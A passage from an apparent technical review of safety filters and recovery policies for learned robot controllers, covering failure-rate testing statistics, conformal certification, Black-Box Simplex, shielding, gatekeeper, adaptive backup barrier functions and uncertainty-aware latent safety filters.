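| Strongest | 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Middle | 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Weakest | 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The takeover claim holds for all three recovery policies. Even the weakest failed from only 42% of states in which the robot alone nearly always fell. But the system claim holds only for the strongest. The other two, the poor recovery controllers mentioned in the first section, did more harm than good. PPO's task policy improved with practice, while the robots with these controllers kept leaving the safe region and relying on recovery that often failed.

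*SafeExplorer* recommends running this kind of test before training any task policy. The test results predicted how training would go, whereas the recovery policies' own training rewards did not. But the test can't show whether the monitor will hand over control when the recovery policy is needed. With an earlier takeover rule that measured danger badly, the strongest recovery policy again recovered from at least 96% of the test states, but training falls dropped only to between 33,000 and 35,500. In the runs with that rule, 61% of falls came in episodes where the recovery policy never took over.

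### How many tests a claim needs

Two hundred test states are enough to tell a recovery policy that works 97% of the time from one that works 72% of the time, but they are far too few to measure the failure rates in the earlier sections, such as one in a thousand.

If a recovery policy fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

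(1 − p)ⁿ.

A policy that fails with probability 0.001 per test has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests and a 5% chance of passing 3,000. After about 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. The 95% means that a policy with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. Claiming a failure probability below p at this confidence level takes about 3/p tests without a failure, so a claim of 0.0001 takes about 30,000.

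The claim can still be supported after one failure, but it then requires about 4,700 tests in total, or about 6,300 after two failures. The best Walker2D policy failed about six of 200 tests, so the same method supports only a claim that its failure probability is below about 6%.

An attempt at the USB task lasts at most 12 seconds, so 3,000 attempts would take about ten hours, plus time to reset the robot. That is feasible, but every attempt would have to start from a state where the robot really needs rescuing, and a failed rescue might break something. Testing a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would take about 10,000 hours.

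Testers also have to avoid picking a lucky result. Suppose a team trains 20 recovery policies, each with a true failure probability of exactly 10⁻³, and tests each one 3,000 times. On average, one will pass without a failure, and if the team reports only that one, the 95% figure is wrong. The figure is also wrong if the team retrains a policy after each failure and tests it again until it passes. Tests run before the retraining were of a different policy, so they don't count towards the 3,000.

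It is also easy to run tests that aren't independent of each other. Imagine that a delivery robot's recovery policy passes 100 tests on each of 30 floors, and that whether it fails depends entirely on the floor. The team has 3,000 successes but only 30 independent cases. These support the claim that the policy fails on fewer than about 10% of floors, but not the claim that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of demands. *SafeExplorer* has a similar limit. Its 16,366 takeovers estimate the failure rate for one training run to within half a percentage point, but they don't show how much the rate would vary between runs.

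### Tests have to match the demands

The arithmetic also holds only if the test demands come from the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose the delivery robot's recovery policy never fails on dry floors but fails on 1% of demands on wet floors. If 2% of the test demands are on wet floors, its failure probability in testing is 2 in 10,000, and it has a 55% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. In a building where 30% of demands are on wet floors, its failure probability is 30 in 10,000.

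Designers often have to choose the test states before there is any task policy to produce them. The *SafeExplorer* team trained its recovery policies from random joint positions, heights and tilts meant to mimic the trouble a learning robot gets into, and first tested them on similar states. The researchers point out that this tests the policy on states the designer samples, not on those the task policy leads to. For example, they always started the robot face up, but a robot learning to run can end up face down. They therefore also ran the recovery policy from the takeover states recorded in training, which gave the figure of 8.7%.

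Even recorded takeover states go out of date, because retraining the task policy changes which states the recovery policy has to handle. Ant's recovery policy was the same with and without the imitation, but it failed on 8.7% of takeovers with one task policy and 29.6% with the other. Testing it only with the first task policy would have underestimated its failure rate with the second by a factor of 3.4.

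If no kind of takeover state is more than K times as common in operation as it was in the tests, the failure probability can't rise by more than a factor of K. With K = 3, testers who want to claim a failure probability of 10⁻³ in operation would have to show a third of that in testing, which takes about 9,000 tests without a failure. K is hard to justify, though, because a new task policy may reach states that never came up in the tests, and no value of K is large enough for those.

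### Certifying a learned filter with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns test results into a guarantee about the next case. It assumes nothing about how the system works or what the distribution of cases looks like, but the cases must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

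To bound the chance that a system with a safety filter fails on its next run, testers run it N times and score each run by its smallest safety margin, with a negative score for a failure. If the next run is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 scores. If k of the N runs failed, the next can fail only by taking one of the lowest k + 1 places, so its chance of failure is at most (k + 1)/(N + 1).

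That figure is an average over all the sets of tests that could have been drawn, and a particular set may contain unusually few failures. Testers can allow for this by choosing a small probability β that the guarantee is wrong. They then find the failure probability at which a system would have only a chance β of producing k failures or fewer. The figure of 3,000 tests comes from this calculation with k equal to zero.

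*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) applies the method to a filter for a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The person may be walking or riding a Segway, and may be heading for any of nine places. The filter keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it as the person moves. It is called a belief-space filter because its state includes these probabilities, or beliefs, as well as positions and speeds. Once a possibility becomes unlikely enough, the filter stops guarding against the movements that go with it, so the car can be less cautious. But if the filter rules out the true possibility, the person may move in a way it no longer guards against.

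The filter's recovery policy and the function that decides when to use it are both neural networks. Hu drew 20,000 starting states from the region the filter had learned to classify as safe, simulated ten seconds from each, and set β at one in 100,000. In 338 of the 438 failures, the person moved in a way that the filter had ruled out.

Hu therefore trained another network to predict from the starting state whether the car's beliefs would be reliable, then repeated the test using only states that passed this check.

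| Starting states | Failures in 20,000 runs | Observed safety | Certified safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole learned safe region | 438 | 97.8% | 97.34% |
| Only where the beliefs should be reliable | 107 | 99.5% | 99.21% |

The extra check rejects about 5% of starting states. In those states, the car has to hand control back to a human driver or use a more cautious filter, and the certificate doesn't cover what happens next.

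A certified safety of 99.21% still allows almost eight failures per thousand runs. Even with no failures, 20,000 runs at the same β would have certified only 99.94%. The 99.21% also covers the whole system, including runs in which the recovery policy never had to act. If the recovery policy took over in one run in ten, for example, and all 107 failures were among those runs, it would have failed in about 5% of them.

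The guarantee applies to new runs that come from the same distribution as the tests. The starting states must be drawn independently from the certified region, and the person must follow the same fixed policy as in the tests. Hu also assumes that the car's actions don't change the distribution of the interactions, but accepts that this may fail when the filter strongly influences the other person's behavior. A pedestrian who jumps back when the car swerves could break the assumption.

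The simulated person was at least a difficult opponent. Hu had trained it to cause failures, and it learned to move ambiguously so that the car couldn't identify what kind of person it was facing. Based on experience with such filters, Hu expects less hostile people to cause fewer failures, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

The certificate also applies only to the task policy that drove the car in the tests. Unlike the cart's proof, it stops applying when engineers retrain that policy, so they have to run the 20,000 tests again. The tests are easy to repeat in a simulator, but on a real road they would take about 55 hours of encounters with someone who is trying to cause a crash.

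## Can checking each recovery plan replace trust in the policy that made it?

Retraining either policy makes test results like Hu's out of date. Evidence that didn't depend on the policies would last longer. If a recovery policy fails on 5% of demands, a program that could identify bad recovery plans before they were used could reject them and keep the other 95%. The cart's monitor already does something like this when it simulates braking before each action. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea with a design that stays safe even if both policies are wrong.

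### Keeping a checked plan in store

The original Simplex architecture needs a recovery policy that engineers have verified in advance. Black-Box Simplex instead has a checker, a monitor that examines whole plans. The recovery policy outputs a list of commands, not just the next one. Each control cycle has five steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The recovery policy proposes a plan that begins with this action and continues with its own commands.
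3. The checker simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the plan in store. If not, the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list. If only one command is left, the system keeps it and repeats it.
5. The machine moves to its next state, and the cycle starts again.

A plan is permanently safe if carrying it out, and then repeating its last command forever, never leads to failure under any disturbance the model allows.

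Suppose the cart is 11.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The task policy proposes to hold this speed for one cycle, and the recovery policy adds "brake". In simulation the cart stops half a metre short of the wall, so the checker stores the plan. The cart holds its speed for the cycle, which leaves only "brake" in the store. The task policy then proposes to hold speed again, but a fault makes the recovery policy add "accelerate". The checker rejects this plan, so the cart brakes as stored, from 10.5 m, and stops in time. It would also have stopped if the recovery policy had sent no plan, or if the checker had run out of time. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the policies on separate hardware, so that a crash in one of them can't bring down the checker.

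Their safety theorem has two conditions. The first stored plan must be permanently safe, and the checker must accept only permanently safe plans. The system then never fails, whatever the two policies output. The proof shows by induction that the store always holds a plan that is permanently safe from the current state:

1. This is true at the start, by assumption.
2. If it is true at the beginning of a cycle, it is still true after the check, because only a permanently safe plan can replace the stored one.
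3. After the system carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, because following it simply continues the same safe path.

Every command the machine receives comes from the store, so the machine never reaches a failure state. The proof does not depend on how either policy chooses its commands.

A checker that rejected every plan would also satisfy the theorem, but the machine would never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the task policy keeps full control. Each of its actions must leave at least one permanently safe plan available, the recovery policy must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the checker must accept every permanently safe plan. With a perfect checker, a poor recovery policy makes the system less useful without making it less safe.

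### Colliding robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The recovery policy only tries to move every robot out of the circle. Both policies solve an optimisation problem at each step, and the experimenters made them unreliable by stopping the solver early. In a run with seven robots, the recovery policy proposed a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The checker rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a run with twelve robots, the system fell back on its stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

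Each plan ends with the robots moving in straight lines at constant speed, so the checker also needs a rule for all the time after that. It accepts a plan only if no two of these straight paths cross. This rule doesn't guarantee that the robots stay 1.7 units apart. If a fast robot is behind a slow one on a parallel line one unit away, their paths never cross, but the fast robot comes too close as it overtakes. A recovery policy that sends the robots outward is unlikely to produce such a plan, but the theorem requires every plan the checker accepts to be safe, including plans from a broken policy.

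The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft. The recovery policy was a set of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There were good reasons to distrust it:

- Nobody had proved the original system correct, and the compression lost information.
- Most analysis of the system had covered only two aircraft at a time.
- The networks' advice assumes that an aircraft turns at once, but an F-16 has to roll first.

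The aircraft began on a large circle, and the task policy flew them all straight towards the centre. The first stored plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever. The checker required them to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 ft |

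With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft closer to their direct routes. In a test with seven aircraft, the experimenters lowered the required separation to 1,000 and then 500 feet by changing only the checker.

This checker has a better rule for the end of a plan. The aircraft must be flying nearly level, and the distance between every pair must have been growing for several seconds. Two aircraft that are moving apart in straight flight at constant speed will keep moving apart.

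The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft was enough because the simulated aircraft behaved just as the checker predicted. Computing time could also be a problem in practice. The laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, while the system chooses new commands every two seconds. With a slow checker, the aircraft would spend more time following stored plans, but the system wouldn't become unsafe.

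### What model predictive shielding and gatekeeper have to trust

The cart's monitor in the first section used model predictive shielding, which stores no commands. When a check fails, the recovery policy takes control and must repeat what it did in the simulation one cycle earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) allows this policy to be an unverified neural network. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and not random, and that perception is accurate. Under these assumptions, a fixed policy repeats its simulated behaviour exactly. A policy might not do so if it chose actions at random, or if engineers updated it between the check and the takeover.

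Bastani divides recovery between two controllers. A learned one brings the machine close to an equilibrium, such as a pole standing upright on a cart, and a verified linear one keeps it there. In a cart experiment, a task policy trained on runs of 200 steps was tested on runs of 1,000 steps. Almost none of the states it visited were safe without a shield, but all were safe with a shield that used both controllers. A shield that used only the linear controller was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved, so it needed the learned controller to do its job.

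Like Black-Box Simplex, the gatekeeper method stores a plan. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes how the system follows the stored plan if gatekeeper finds no new valid one. Gatekeeper also searches for the longest time that the task policy can stay in control before the recovery policy must take over. Kim and colleagues show that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that considers only one takeover time, the next control cycle.

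Gatekeeper relies on longer predictions because it plans further ahead. In a simulated highway test, its plans ran the task policy for up to six seconds and then the recovery policy for three. Plans from model predictive shielding ran the task policy for only 0.05 seconds before the same three seconds of recovery. The longer plans kept the task policy in control 100% of the time, compared with 67.5% for model predictive shielding. Gatekeeper can also leave the task policy in control for several cycles without a new search, but the guarantee then depends on the task policy behaving as simulated.

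| Design | What controls the machine after a failed check | What has to behave as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Simplex | The stored commands | The machine |
| Model predictive shielding | The recovery policy | The machine and the recovery policy |
| Gatekeeper | The rest of the stored plan | The machine, the recovery policy, and the task policy until the switch |

Black-Box Simplex has the shortest entry in the last column, but its stored commands are fixed and can't correct for a gust of wind or a slippery floor. The checker has to allow for every such disturbance in advance. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots by calculating the entire region each robot might reach, which took about two milliseconds. When the robots' speeds were uncertain, these regions grew during the plan because the commands didn't react to errors. A feedback controller would keep the regions smaller,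 but then the guarantee would depend on that controller.

All three designs also need plans that end somewhere safe. For gatekeeper, this is an invariant set of a known controller. The condition appears in the safety proof of *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) and in the definition of a backup set in *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025). Someone therefore still has to prove or justify a small recovery policy, even if a learned one handles the difficult part. This is easier than verifying the whole recovery. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that the end set can be small and simple, because planning during operation enlarges the region from which the machine can reach it.

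### A budget for risk when the model is learned

These designs assume that someone supplies an accurate model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead describes a system that learns the model while it operates. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both a best guess and a range of outcomes. The range is wider where there is little data, so the system is more cautious in unfamiliar states.

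In this method, a state is ε-recoverable if, after the task policy acts once, the recovery policy can bring the machine into an invariant set within N steps, without a failure on the way, with probability at least 1 − ε. To check this, the shield predicts an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) for each step that should contain the machine's state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last lies within the invariant set, the shield allows the task policy's action. Otherwise the recovery policy acts.

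As with RECREG, each step has its own risk allowance, and these add up over a run of T steps:

P(failure) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T.

A total risk of 0.01 split evenly over 1,000 steps allows a risk of 10⁻⁵ per step. For a run of unlimited length, the allowed risk per step can shrink over time so that the sum stays finite. But under Goodall's suggested schedule, with the same total of 0.01, it falls to about 10⁻⁹ by step 1,000.

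Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. The shielded system had some violations early in training, while its model was still inaccurate, but none on any task by the end. A standard method called CPO, which limits violations only on average, had safety rates of 90% to 100%. But CPO had a harder problem, because it was not given a recovery policy in advance. The shield could also reduce reward. When the goal was to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, the shielded system earned an average reward of about 31, compared with 152 for CPO.

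The safety bounds published with these results should be read with caution. Goodall gives the risk allowance as 10⁻⁵ per step, but most of the bounds, such as 98% safety over 200 steps, correspond to 10⁻⁴. The method also assumes that prediction errors follow a normal distribution. In the obstacle tasks, simulated samples failed a test of this assumption at well over half of the predicted steps. The departures from normality were small, but a risk of 10⁻⁵ depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, about which the test's 5,000 samples provide almost no information.

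The strongest assumption is that someone can supply a recovery policy before learning starts, in the form of a linear controller and a set that is invariant under it. Goodall derived both from the simulators, so the experiments don't show how to obtain them for a machine whose dynamics are unknown.

The results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show how much depends on this step. Its invariant set was so small that the shield overrode the task policy at every timestep. The robot had a perfect safety record and earned the full reward for staying upright, but the supplied controller chose every action. Even that small set was supported only by tests, since Goodall enlarged it as long as 256 simulated runs stayed inside. By the calculation in the previous section, 256 independent runs without a failure support only an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure probability, which is far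 above the 10⁻⁴ per step used for Hopper.

### Verifying a certificate only where the machine is going

A run-time check can also examine a certificate instead of a plan. Clement and colleagues verify their neural certificates before deployment, so their filter only has to evaluate small networks during operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) verifies a certificate only for the states that the machine could reach soon.

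They argue that checking a single path takes far less computation, since it needs only about 100 points, while a grid over six variables can need a trillion. The real saving is smaller because the monitor has only the limits on the machine's commands, not the commands themselves, so it has to check a widening cone of possible states.

The monitor observes the machine every T seconds, and its theorem requires each check to finish within T seconds. The result must then stay valid for another T seconds, until the next result arrives, and still leave h seconds for a recovery. Each check must therefore cover the 2T + h seconds after it begins. If T is 0.1 seconds and a recovery takes 2 seconds, each check covers 2.2 seconds.

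Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Full verification of one of the larger certificates they tried had not finished after two hours, while the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average and found violations in that certificate. For another certificate, which full verification had shown to be invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An invalid certificate can still be correct in the states the machine is about to visit. Looking further ahead reveals more of its errors, but some of them will be in states the machine never reaches.

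The monitor only raises a warning, and a fail-safe system then has to act. Henzinger and colleagues note that this system may not act in time if the machine is already close to leaving the certified region. Black-Box Simplex doesn't have this problem because it always has a checked plan ready. Checking the certificate at run time removes the need to verify all of it, but someone still has to show that the recovery policy can save the machine within h seconds.

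### Whether this is less to trust

With Black-Box Simplex, engineers no longer need to trust the recovery policy, but they still have to trust five other things:

- The checker must be right about every plan it accepts. The rule for crossing robot paths shows that even a short rule can be wrong.
- The checker's model must cover everything that matters while the plan runs. The F-16 model has no variable for fuel, so it treats circling forever as safe.
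- The state estimate must be accurate and up to date. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements of a safety filter. If the cart's position reading is 0.1 seconds old, a cart that seems to be 11.5 m from the wall is really at 10.5 m, and the accepted plan makes it hit the wall at about 2.2 m/s.
- The first stored plan must be safe. This is easy for robots at rest, but there may be no such plan for a machine that is already in trouble when the system starts.
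- The end state must really be safe. A car that stops at the side of the road is usually safe, but one that stops on a railway crossing is not.

A proof made before deployment also relies on most of these assumptions. Mehmood and colleagues note that traditional methods need the model too. Checking each plan therefore gains little for a recovery policy as simple as a brake, and it adds a component that has to finish on time.

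The gain is much larger for a learned policy that nobody can verify. The checker has to evaluate only one plan from one state, while a proof about the policy has to cover every state in which it might take over. Evaluating a plan is usually easier than finding one, just as checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it. The checker also stays valid when engineers retrain either policy. But some designs that check backup manoeuvres while the machine runs gain less. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that the guarantees of backup-based filters still depend on whether the backup policies and certificates that people supply are valid.

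Under the safety theorem, the recovery policy's quality is irrelevant to safety only if the checker is perfect. Suppose a checker accepts every safe plan but also accepts one in every thousand unsafe plans. If 1% of a recovery policy's plans are unsafe, about one accepted plan in 100,000 is unsafe. If 99% of its plans are unsafe, about one accepted plan in 11 is. Once an unsafe plan has been accepted and stored, a rejected proposal would make the system carry it out, perhaps when the task policy would have managed well by itself. A recovery policy that learned by trial and error to get its plans accepted could do even worse, because it might learn to produce the kind of unsafe plan that the checker misses. Testers therefore need to measure how many of a recovery policy's plans are unsafe before the checker filters them.

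## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong?

Proofs and run-time checks both depend on a model of how the machine moves. The proof for the cart is based on brakes that slow it at 5 m/s². Suppose the floor is wet and they slow it at only 4 m/s². The cart is moving at 10 m/s and starts to brake just over 10 m from the wall, which is enough according to the proof. On the wet floor it needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

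The proof is still valid, but it assumes better brakes than the cart has. A run-time check that simulated braking at 5 m/s² would be wrong for the same reason. Even a small error can cause a crash when the monitor leaves no margin. If the cart actually brakes at 4.9 m/s², it needs 20 cm more to stop than the proof allows and hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

### Proving safety for a range of floors

The usual repair is to replace the single braking figure with a range, and prove safety for the weakest braking in it, b_min. The cart's margin becomes

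m = d − v²/(2b_min).

If the brakes really deliver b, the margin changes at the rate

−v + v × b/b_min = v × (b/b_min − 1).

While the cart brakes, the margin stays constant if b equals b_min and grows if the brakes are stronger, so the cart stops in time for every b in the range. The drawback is a longer stopping distance.

| Weakest braking in the range | Distance required at 10 m/s | Result if the floor allows only 3 m/s² |
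|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | Hits the wall at 6.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | Hits the wall at 5 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | Stops at the wall |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | Stops with 8.3 m to spare |

With the 0.1-second control cycle included, lowering b_min from 5 to 4 raises the distance the monitor requires from 11.4 m to 14.0 m. On a dry floor, the monitor then interrupts the task policy 2.6 m earlier than it needs to. The proof still depends on somebody justifying the value of b_min. If b_min is 4 and the robot meets a floor that allows only 3, the guarantee fails just as it did before.

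### Bounding the gap between predicted and true motion

The cart's stopping distance has a simple formula, but for most machines a filter has to simulate the recovery policy and allow for errors in the simulation. One such filter, built with backup control barrier functions, simulates the recovery policy from the present state and measures the safety margin along the simulated path. It then applies the action closest to the task policy's proposal that keeps this margin from shrinking too fast, with a stricter limit on the rate as the margin gets smaller.

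Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, extend the method to a machine that an unknown force is pushing, such as wind. Their filter works as follows:

1. It estimates the force by comparing the machine's actual motion with the model's prediction.
2. It simulates the recovery policy as if the estimated force stayed constant.
3. It calculates a bound on how far the true path could be from the simulated one.
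4. It requires the simulated path to stay clear of failure by a margin large enough to cover that gap.

If the force is constant, one such bound at τ seconds into the recovery is

δ = (r/L) × (exp(Lτ) − 1),

where r is the largest possible error in the estimated acceleration, and L limits how fast two nearby paths can separate. For the cart, L is 1 per second. If r is 1 m/s², as on the wet floor, the bound is 6.4 m after two seconds, but the real gap in position is only 2 m. After five seconds the bound is 147 m, while an error of 1 m/s² can shift the cart by at most 12.5 m. Van Wijk and colleagues point out that tighter bounds exist for particular systems, including linear ones like the cart.

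The estimate improves as the machine moves, so r shrinks from its starting value, the largest force the designers consider possible. For a constant force, r falls towards zero, and for a changing one it falls to a level that depends on how fast the force can change.

One of their simulations is nearly the same as the cart. The task policy accelerates the vehicle towards a boundary at full power, the recovery policy brakes at full power, and an unknown force can strengthen or weaken the braking by up to 8%. The vehicle crossed the boundary when the filter ignored this force. The filter that always assumed the worst force and the filter with the estimator both kept the vehicle safe, but the one with the estimator let it travel faster.

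*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to errors in the machine's own properties, such as its mass. These errors can make a recovery much less effective. Suppose a quadrotor weighs 1 kg in the model and its rotors can produce 20 N of thrust. Net of gravity, it can slow a descent at 10.2 m/s². If it really weighs 1.59 kg, it can slow at only 2.8 m/s² and needs almost four times the height to stop.

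The simulated quadrotor was about 59% heavier than in its model, which also had the wrong values for five other properties, including drag. It had to approach a wall without getting too close, dropping too low or tilting too far. With a filter that relied on the model, the intervention came too late and the quadrotor went below its minimum height. The adaptive filter kept it within all the limits, and the filter's predicted recovery paths gradually came to match the true ones. This was a single simulated flight, so it illustrates the theorem but is little evidence of how often the method would work.

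The proofs for both methods still assume that the range contains the true force or parameter value, and that the recovery policy keeps the machine inside a safe set for every value in that range. Better estimates give the task policy more freedom, but both assumptions remain. At the start, when the error bounds are widest, the filter may find no action that satisfies all its conditions. It can then hand control to the recovery policy. Daş and colleagues suggest a tighter initial range as one way to reduce this problem, but a tighter range is also more likely to exclude the true value.

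Adapting to measurements can make a system less safe than using a fixed range. Suppose the cart's range is 3 to 5 m/s², and measurements from some braking narrow it to 3.9 to 4.1. The cart now allows 12.8 m for stopping instead of 16.7 m. If it then brakes on a wetter patch that allows only 3 m/s², it hits the wall at 4.8 m/s, whereas a cart that had kept the original range would have stopped in time. Daş and colleagues assume that the unknown properties are constant. Van Wijk and colleagues allow the force to change, but only at a limited rate, which rules out a sudden change like the one at the edge of a puddle.

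The machine's motion also has to be informative. A cart rolling at constant speed, for example, provides no data about its brakes. In the estimator that Daş and colleagues use, the error bounds stay wide until the motion is informative, so the filter remains conservative. A robot could brake gently now and then to test the floor, though this would take time.

### Balancing and flying with the wrong mass

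*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the true mass differs from the mass in the model. A learned task policy chooses a control action and how long to hold it, and a monitor predicts the result with a simple linear model. If the predicted angle or position is beyond a limit, a linear recovery controller takes over and holds its command for the shortest allowed interval. The tests changed the mass of three simulated machines by 30% in each direction without adjusting the task policy, the recovery controller or the monitor. The table gives the share of control steps on which the recovery controller took over, averaged over 100 runs.

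| Machine | 30% lighter | Mass as modelled | 30% heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30.48% | 0% | 4.99% |
| Pole on a cart | 13.91% | 0% | 0.81% |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.14% |

All three machines stayed stable at every mass. The pendulum was the most sensitive because its takeover limit is only 1.9° below the angle at which the recovery controller would run out of torque, compared with a margin of 9° for the quadrotor. The pendulum's results also depended on its starting angle, which the average doesn't show. Runs that started near upright went well, while those that started further over needed the recovery controller repeatedly.

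The model's error was dangerous when the real pendulum was lighter than the model assumed, because a lighter pendulum swings faster than the monitor predicts. In the previous example, the error was dangerous because the quadrotor was heavier than assumed. Designers therefore can't assume that the heaviest load is the worst case.

A wrong model also changes how much the system relies on its recovery policy. With the correct mass, the pendulum never needed its recovery controller, so a flaw in the controller would have done no harm. When the mass was wrong, the controller took over on 30.48% of the light pendulum's steps, where the same flaw could have mattered. Retraining the task policy with randomly varied masses reduced these takeovers to zero.

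The proof behind the recovery controller covers only the linear model with the original mass, so only tests support the good results at other masses. For a more realistic quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, the proof fails even at the original mass, because the controller updates too slowly. That quadrotor also passed the mass tests, but its recovery controller never took over, so those tests don't show whether the controller could save an aircraft whose mass differs from the model's.

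### A model that imagines an escape

Engineers can write down a range for mass or braking, but they have no such parameters for a tower of wooden blocks seen through a camera. Instead, they can train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A latent safety filter learns both its safety critic and its recovery policy from futures that the world model predicts.

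The critic learns the value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with the sign reversed so that recoverable states have positive values. For a latent state z, it is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the highest V that any action can reach next},

where ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure. V is therefore the lowest safety margin on the best available path. (In practice, training discounts later steps slightly.)

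Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of how the guarantee can fail. A simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data never include the car entering the rectangle. When the world model simulates the car entering the rectangle, it predicts that the car will suddenly jump out to a safe place.

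Suppose the true margins along that path are 3, 2 and −1, so its value, the lowest margin, is −1. The world model predicts 3, 2 and 5 instead, for a value of 2. The recovery policy then learns to treat driving into the rectangle as safe, and might do so to avoid the circle. Because the policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will choose a dangerous action whose value is overestimated more readily than a safe one whose value is underestimated.

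Their remedy, UNISafe, treats imagined steps as failures when the prediction is too uncertain. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, starting each from different random weights. Where there are plenty of data, the networks should agree. Where there are none, they are more likely to disagree. The uncertainty score is

u = spread of all the predictions combined − average spread of each network's own prediction.

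Spread here is a form of entropy. u is zero if every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, because their predictions match even though the outcome is random, and high if each predicts a narrow range in a different place. The filter counts a step as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε, so the recovery policy learns to avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations.

Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal prediction, using recordings they kept out of training. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms, since most steps in a new recording of the familiar kind will probably stay below ε. The guarantee doesn't limit how many dangerous unfamiliar steps also stay below ε, because the team has no examples of those to calibrate with.

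In one test, the car's world model was trained on 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The filter still correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. But raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row in the table covers 1,000 random starting positions.

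| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, but counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but the arm still failed in one in five runs. The version in the last row failed slightly less often, mostly by not finishing the task. Seo and colleagues also tested a physical arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had brought the tower down, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain latent filter. They say the method does not guarantee zero failures, and that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

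### When the networks agree on the wrong answer

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated version of the wet floor. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned from the same drives, so they agreed on the wrong prediction, and the uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

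Another existing method, ACoFi, checks whether the critic's values are consistent from one step to the next. It failed too, because a critic trained on a wrong model can still be consistent with that model.

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly, by comparing the latent state the model predicted at each step with the one inferred from the new camera image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius, q, around the next prediction, and searches within q for the latent state with the lowest V. It then judges the proposed action by this worst case. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the radius grew, and the recovery policy took over in time to avoid the obstacle.

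The rule that sets the radius q is meant to let the error exceed it on a chosen share of steps, such as 20%. In the experiments, each error outside the radius moves an internal setting by 0.04 towards caution, and each error inside moves it back by 0.01. The filter also limits q to a maximum based on earlier recordings, to exclude latent states that make no physical sense. If the real errors are larger than this maximum, the filter can't fully allow for them.

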